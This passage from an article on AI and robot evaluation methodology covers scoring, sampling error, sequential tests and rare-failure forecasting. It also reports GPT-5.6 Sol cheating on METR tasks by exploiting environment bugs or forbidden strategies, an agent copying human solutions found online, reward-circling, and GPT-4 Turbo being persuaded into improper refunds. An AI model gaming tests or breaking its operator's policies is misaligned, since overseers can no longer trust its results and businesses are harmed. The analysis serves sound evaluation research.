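recorded: 0.95 − 0.05 × 15 = +0.20

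true: 0.90 − 0.10 × 15 = −0.60.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the result depended on how it scored cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It normally scores such attempts as failures.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
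|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 30 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 40 are cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (30/60) if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

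The time horizon magnifies this difference. Going from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds of success by about 5.4. If that happens at every task length, and each doubling of length halves the odds, the horizon also becomes 5.4 times as long. If each doubling divides the odds by only 1.41, the horizon becomes about 30 times as long. (These figures are invented, but METR's highest estimate for Sol is at least 24 times its lowest.)

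METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest depends heavily on which attempts METR detected as cheating and on the decision to score them as failures. The middle figure leaves those attempts out, which removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so its interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

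Counting cheating as failure is the best guide for someone who needs the model to follow the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding attempts that involved cheating is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have done. If it cheats mainly on tasks it couldn't have done, the resulting success rate is too high. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a pass by any means, which few users want.

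The choice greatly changes how capable Sol looks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

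### Full and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Long tasks also raise the question of how to score unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives their formulas, for N tasks with scores s from 0 to 1:

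partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = (number of tasks with s = 1) / N.

The partial score is therefore an average reward, and full completion is a success rate with the pass mark at 1. These are the results for the three leading models when they could take several actions at a time. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
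|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate was about 5 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score because it got further on the tasks it didn't finish. On tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, every model in that comparison had a completion rate of zero, although partial scores stayed high.

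A partial score from one model can't be compared with a completion rate from another. Qwen-CUA-Max and Claude Opus 4.8 are nearly tied, with completion rates of 21.2% and 20.6% and partial scores of 53.3% and 54.8%, respectively. But comparing the 53.3% partial score that *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports for Qwen-CUA-Max with Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% completion rate would make Qwen-CUA-Max look far ahead.

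The set of tasks has to match too. *RSIAgent* uses the 82 tasks from the August 2026 release that run offline, while the results in the table cover all 108 tasks in the June release. A partial score on the smaller set and a completion rate on the full set differ in both metric and tasks, so nobody can tell from the percentages alone how much of the gap comes from the models.

The more useful score depends on whether a person will finish the task. Someone who will check and complete the expense claim benefits from a draft that is mostly right, but a company that submits claims automatically needs the whole task done correctly, because a claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim.

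### Which summary is easier to corrupt

The case against expected reward is that agents have more ways to exploit it. If an agent can collect reward at every step without limit, it may gain more by circling than by finishing the task, whereas a success counts only once. A single recording error can also distort the average reward. If one episode in 1,000 wrongly records a reward of 1,000,000, the average rises by about 1,000, but the success rate rises by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

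Defenders of expected reward can reply that a yes-or-no score makes every grading error as large as possible. An agent that fools a pass/fail test gets full credit, while one that fools a single checkpoint out of 27 gets about 4% of the credit if the checkpoints have equal weight. Errors against the agent grow in the same way. If each of 27 checkpoints independently has a 1% chance of rejecting correct work, a perfect run fails to get full credit

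1 − 0.99²⁷ = 24%

of the time, although its partial score averages 99%.

Success rate seems harder to inflate than expected reward when success is a clear event that isn't used in training, such as crossing the finish line. When the success test is also the training reward, as it often is for coding models, the two summaries are the same number and success rate loses this advantage. Whether the agent was trained on the measure therefore matters more than which summary a tester reports.

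One check is to keep a success signal out of training, as *SOLE-R1* did. OpenAI could have recorded whether the boat finished the race without rewarding the agent for it. If the score rises while the share of finished races stays flat, the agent is exploiting the score. But a hidden signal can also be faulty, and it becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model. An agent can also take shortcuts without seeing the tests. In METR's 2025 study, which hid the tests, the agent found the human solution online in several runs, which METR had to exclude.

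Another check is for people to review a sample of results without knowing which model produced them or how the grader scored them. The sample should include recorded failures as well as successes. Suppose the grader passes 80% of runs, and reviewers find that 80% of the passes and 10% of the failures are good work. The estimated true success rate is

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 66%.

Doing this separately for each model would show whether the grader favors one of them. The reviewers need checking too, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had already merged.

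Someone has to read the log of what the agent did to catch a copied solution, because the copied code itself may be good. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark's purpose is to predict how an agent will behave in use, where an unexpected shortcut may not exist. This is their reply to the objection that only outcomes matter, so a success by such a shortcut is still a success.

In the airline logs, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. An airline that compared only their pass^5 scores would not know that GPT-4 Turbo was much more likely to give improper refunds to persistent customers.

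## How much a limited number of trials can show

Even if every recorded result is correct, a tester sees only some of the episodes that a policy could produce, so the results depend partly on luck. This sampling error affects estimates of expected reward more than estimates of success rate when failures are rare and heavily penalized.

Policy A on the larger lake earns a reward of 1 in 95% of episodes and loses 30 in the rest, so its true expected reward is −0.55. A test of 20 trials could give these results.

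| Falls in 20 trials | Chance of this result | Success rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 38% | 95% | −0.55 |
| 2 | 19% | 90% | −2.10 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 85% or less | −3.65 or less |

More than a third of the time, an evaluator would report 100% success and a mean reward of +1 for a policy that does worse than never setting out.

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. Over n trials,

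standard error of a success rate = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

standard error of a mean reward = (standard deviation of the returns) / √n.

With 100 trials of policy A, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the success rate and 0.68 for the mean reward, which is larger than the expected reward. Policy A has only two possible returns, 31 apart, so its mean reward is 1 − 31 × (share of falls), and any error in the share of falls is multiplied by 31. Policy B's success rate of 70% has a larger standard error, 4.6 points, but its returns are only 2 apart, so the standard error of its mean reward is 0.09.

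A hundred trials are therefore enough to show that policy A usually succeeds, but not enough to show whether anyone should use it, because its mean reward over those trials would still come out positive 26% of the time. Halving a standard error takes four times as many trials, and reducing policy A's to 0.1 would take about 4,600. If the damage also varied from one failure to another, as it does when damage follows a power law, the mean would be even harder to estimate.

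### After a run of successes

When every trial in a test succeeds, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this doesn't mean the true success rate is 100%.

A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate f could be without making the clean record very surprising. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

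f = 3 / n.

After 20 clean trials, the failure rate could still be about 15%. After 300, it could still be 1%.

If a failure loses 30 times what a success gains, the break-even rule requires a failure rate below 1 in 31, so a tester needs about 3 × 31 = 93 trials without a failure. Good policies will often miss that standard. One that fails in 1% of episodes has an expected reward of 0.69, but it gets through 93 trials without a failure only 39% of the time. A tester who allows for one failure needs about 147 trials.

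### A robot study with 25 runs per policy

Few people who test real robots run 93 trials, because someone has to reset the scene by hand after each one. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) used their own robots in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* to show how easily small tests mislead.

In one test, a pair of robot arms had to fold a T-shirt three times and center it on the table. Two policies were run 25 times each, and one succeeded in 72% of its runs and the other in 80%. The standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so the 8-point difference doesn't show that either policy is better.

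The shirt's starting position affected success far more than the choice of policy did. The researchers ran each policy five times from each of five positions. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the positions. From the other two, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the second in 5 of 10. A tester who happened to give one policy mostly easy positions and the other mostly hard ones would have measured a large difference in success rate that came from the positions rather than the policies.

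The researchers later ran the first policy eight more times from four of the same positions, in a rearranged laboratory. It failed every time, after succeeding in 13 of 20 earlier runs from those positions. If its success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,400, so something in the room had probably changed the policy's performance. More trials in the original layout would not have revealed this, because a standard error covers only the kinds of variation that the trials include.

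Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running, and matching the starting positions by overlaying camera images. They also recommend defining success in writing beforehand. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, and they couldn't agree whether it had succeeded.

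### What a rubric adds

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps of a task, which the evaluator answers during each run. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used one to evaluate three policies at flipping a pancake and serving it on a plate. The weakest policy succeeded in 4 of 23 runs, or 17%. But it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, and 18 of its 19 failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards. Its developers would know from the rubric which step to work on, which they could not learn from the success rate alone.

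A rubric can also help show which policy is better, because a run that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails at the start. For scores between 0 and 1, partial credit never varies more than a yes-or-no score with the same average, and it usually varies less. But it may shrink the difference between the policies. If each of the five pancake steps counts equally, the weakest policy scores 68% and the strongest 93%. The gap falls from 66 points to 26 and the standard error from 12 points to 5, so the evidence is about as strong as before. Partial credit did not help here because both policies always completed the early steps.

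In another test, one policy put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 runs, and a second did so in 14 of 20. The first failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too soon in six runs. The second picked it up every time, and all six of its failures came afterwards. If the two were equally good at grasping and holding the bar, a difference at least this large would appear only about 2% of the time. This suggests a real difference, but when a rubric has many questions, a striking difference on one of them is more likely to arise by chance. A tester who wants to use such a result to rank policies should choose the question before the runs.

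### How many trials settle a comparison

A common standard for planning a test is to allow a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good policies and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. This requires the true gap to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second). Solving for the number of trials gives

trials per policy = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

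| True success rates | Trials needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 56% and 92% | 20 |
| 40% and 60% | 94 |
| 45% and 55% | 388 |
| 72% and 80% | 443 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |

If two policies each succeed about half the time, reliably detecting a ten-point difference in their success rates takes about 400 trials of each. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. With 50 trials of each, the difference has to be nearly 30 points to be detected reliably.

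By the same calculation, about 33 trials of each lake policy are enough to show that policy A succeeds more often than policy B. Showing that B has the higher expected reward takes about 400 trials of each, because the falls make A's mean reward so uncertain. A tester with 50 trials of each would probably have good evidence that A has the higher success rate but no conclusive evidence about expected reward, even though B is the policy to use.

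*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that robotics researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials. The team tested two well-known robot policies, Octo and OpenVLA, 100 times each on putting a toy carrot on a plate. OpenVLA succeeded 76% of the time and Octo 68%, but this was not enough data to tell which was better. Octo's success rate was 59% in 100 further runs where distracting objects appeared more often, which was also not enough to tell whether the change made it worse. The researchers estimate that answering either question would take about 500 trials per condition.

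Some laboratories now run larger tests. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Simulated tasks usually had 200 trials. The team ran the real trials blind and in random order, scored longer tasks with rubrics as well as by success, and marked which differences were statistically significant. They also tried to make the tasks hard enough for success rates near 50%, where differences are clearest.

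Even 200 simulated trials were often too few to show which of two policies was better on a single task. The team compared policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one with policies trained only on that one task. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on only 3 of 16 familiar tasks and significantly worse on one, but it was clearly better when the team pooled results across tasks. Pooling provides more evidence without more trials about which training method is better in general, but it doesn't show which policy to use for a particular task, such as stacking plates.

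### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Checking for a significant difference after 20 trials, and running more if there isn't one, makes a false finding more likely because each check could come out significant by luck. If the policies are equally good and the tester checks at five evenly spaced points, using the 5% standard each time, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%.

Snyder and colleagues' test, STEP, allows for repeated checking. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false finding, such as 5%. STEP spreads this chance evenly over the trials. It works out in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point, while keeping the chance of a false finding within the share allotted by then. If the trials run out before one of these combinations occurs, the tester reports that the question is still open.

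A sequential test can detect a large difference in few runs. On folding a towel, a briefly trained policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and a later version in 92%. STEP and two older sequential tests would all have settled that comparison after 17 to 23 runs of each policy. Small differences still take many runs with any sequential test, and the three tests settled neither of the two carrot comparisons.

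STEP handles only success and failure. Its successor, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit and continuous rewards. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence score of 1, run both policies once, and multiply the score by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. They repeat this until the evidence reaches 20 or the trials run out.

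This works like a bet on the new policy, with ξ as the stake. If the new policy is no better, the bettor can't expect to gain, so the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, however often the tester checks the results. N-SCORE chooses the stake that makes the evidence grow as fast as possible, much as a Kelly bettor does to grow wealth.

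The formula also shows why partial credit can save trials. If both policies fail, a yes-or-no score multiplies the evidence by 1, which leaves it unchanged. Suppose instead that the score gives partial credit, and the new policy gets 80% of the way through the task while the old one gets 40%. If ξ is 0.5, the evidence is then multiplied by 1.2, and 17 such pairs would take it past 20.

The researchers applied both tests to five simulated and five real tasks from the Toyota study. The totals include trials of both policies, and any comparison that reached no decision is counted as using all its trials.

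| | All planned trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

On one real task, cutting an apple, a comparison of policies by success rate was still inconclusive after 50 runs of each, but scoring with partial credit gave a conclusive result after 29. The reduction in trials seems to come from the partial-credit rubric rather than the new test, N-SCORE, because an older general-purpose test did about as well with the same partial scores (604 and 260 trials). N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on some comparisons with continuous scores.

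N-SCORE with partial credit tests which policy makes more progress on average. That policy may not be the one that finishes more often, as the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 showed. The method also requires scores with a known minimum and maximum, which rules out measures such as damage with no upper limit. The trials must be independent and run under unchanged conditions, so the requirement isn't met if the laboratory is rearranged partway through.

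### Running the same agent twice

Language-model agents are cheaper to test than robots, and a benchmark may have hundreds of tasks, but testers commonly run each task only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much the score changed when they repeated the whole test. They used the 500 coding problems of SWE-bench Verified, three open models, two sets of agent software and two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. They tested each of the 12 combinations ten times, making 60,000 attempts.

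The best and worst of ten identical tests differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which means two tests of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Announcements of new models and methods are often based on gains of that size.

Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because small rounding differences can still change a word. In one pair of runs, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence differently. In one run it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

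Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full tests of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Nine tests on this benchmark require 4,500 attempts per agent. Their best agent solved about 64% of the problems, and the scores of an agent that solved nearly all of them would probably vary less from test to test.

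Those numbers apply to performance on the same 500 problems. Someone who wants to know how an agent will do on other problems of the same kind faces a further source of error, since a different set might have been easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. For M tasks with N runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within a task) / (N × M).

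A policy's true success rate varies from one task to another, and its results also vary between runs of the same task. Both add to the variance of the estimated average success rate. Testing on more tasks reduces both contributions, while more runs per task reduce only the second.

In one example, a tester runs 20 simulated tasks 20 times each and finds an average success rate of 48%. Treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3. Even unlimited runs of the same tasks would reduce it only to about 7.1. If the tester had run 400 different tasks once each, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. Adding tasks is therefore usually better than repeating them for predicting performance on new tasks, unless the tester also needs pass^k or another measure of consistency.

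Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of the variation caused by differences between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 98 retail tasks before and after reinforcement learning, and its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%. When they compared the results task by task, this gain of 3.9 points had a standard error of only 0.8 points. The improvement would not have been apparent from the two rates alone, since each had a standard error of about 4 points.

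Comparing training methods requires accounting for variation between the policies each method produces, as well as between trials of a single policy. Patterson and colleagues liken an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to one animal. Running one policy fifty times is then like sending one rat through a maze fifty times. The Toyota team points out that the error bars in its study also leave out the randomness of training.

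### Failures too rare to appear in a test

By the 3/n rule, 1,000 outputs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate by direct testing takes about three million trials without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such rare failures from much smaller tests.

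Because a language model's responses vary, every query has some probability of producing the unwanted behavior, though it can be far too small to show up in one response. The researchers estimate this probability by sampling many responses or, for a specific piece of text, calculate it directly from the model. They then use the riskiest queries to study how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

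For a query with probability p, the forecast uses the score

−log(−log p).

If the tail of the distribution has the assumed shape, a graph of this score against the logarithm of the number of queries is nearly straight for the riskiest queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this trend is a straight line on log-log axes, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast failure probability is then about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one response to each would probably have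 shown no failures.

Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the full sets. When they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. In a safety test, overestimating the risk is usually better than underestimating it. Their method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

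These forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries in use. A developer can approximate that distribution with queries from a trial release, but people change what they ask, and anyone trying to provoke a failure will adapt to what works. The tail must also keep its assumed shape beyond the range of the data. If one unusual kind of query causes the failure and none appears in the test, the ten highest scores won't reflect it. With only ten points, a different sample could also give a noticeably different line. Even 90,000 queries is a small number for models that answer billions a day.

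A tester can't read a robot's probability of falling from its policy network. Estimating that probability for one starting position takes as many runs as estimating any other success rate.
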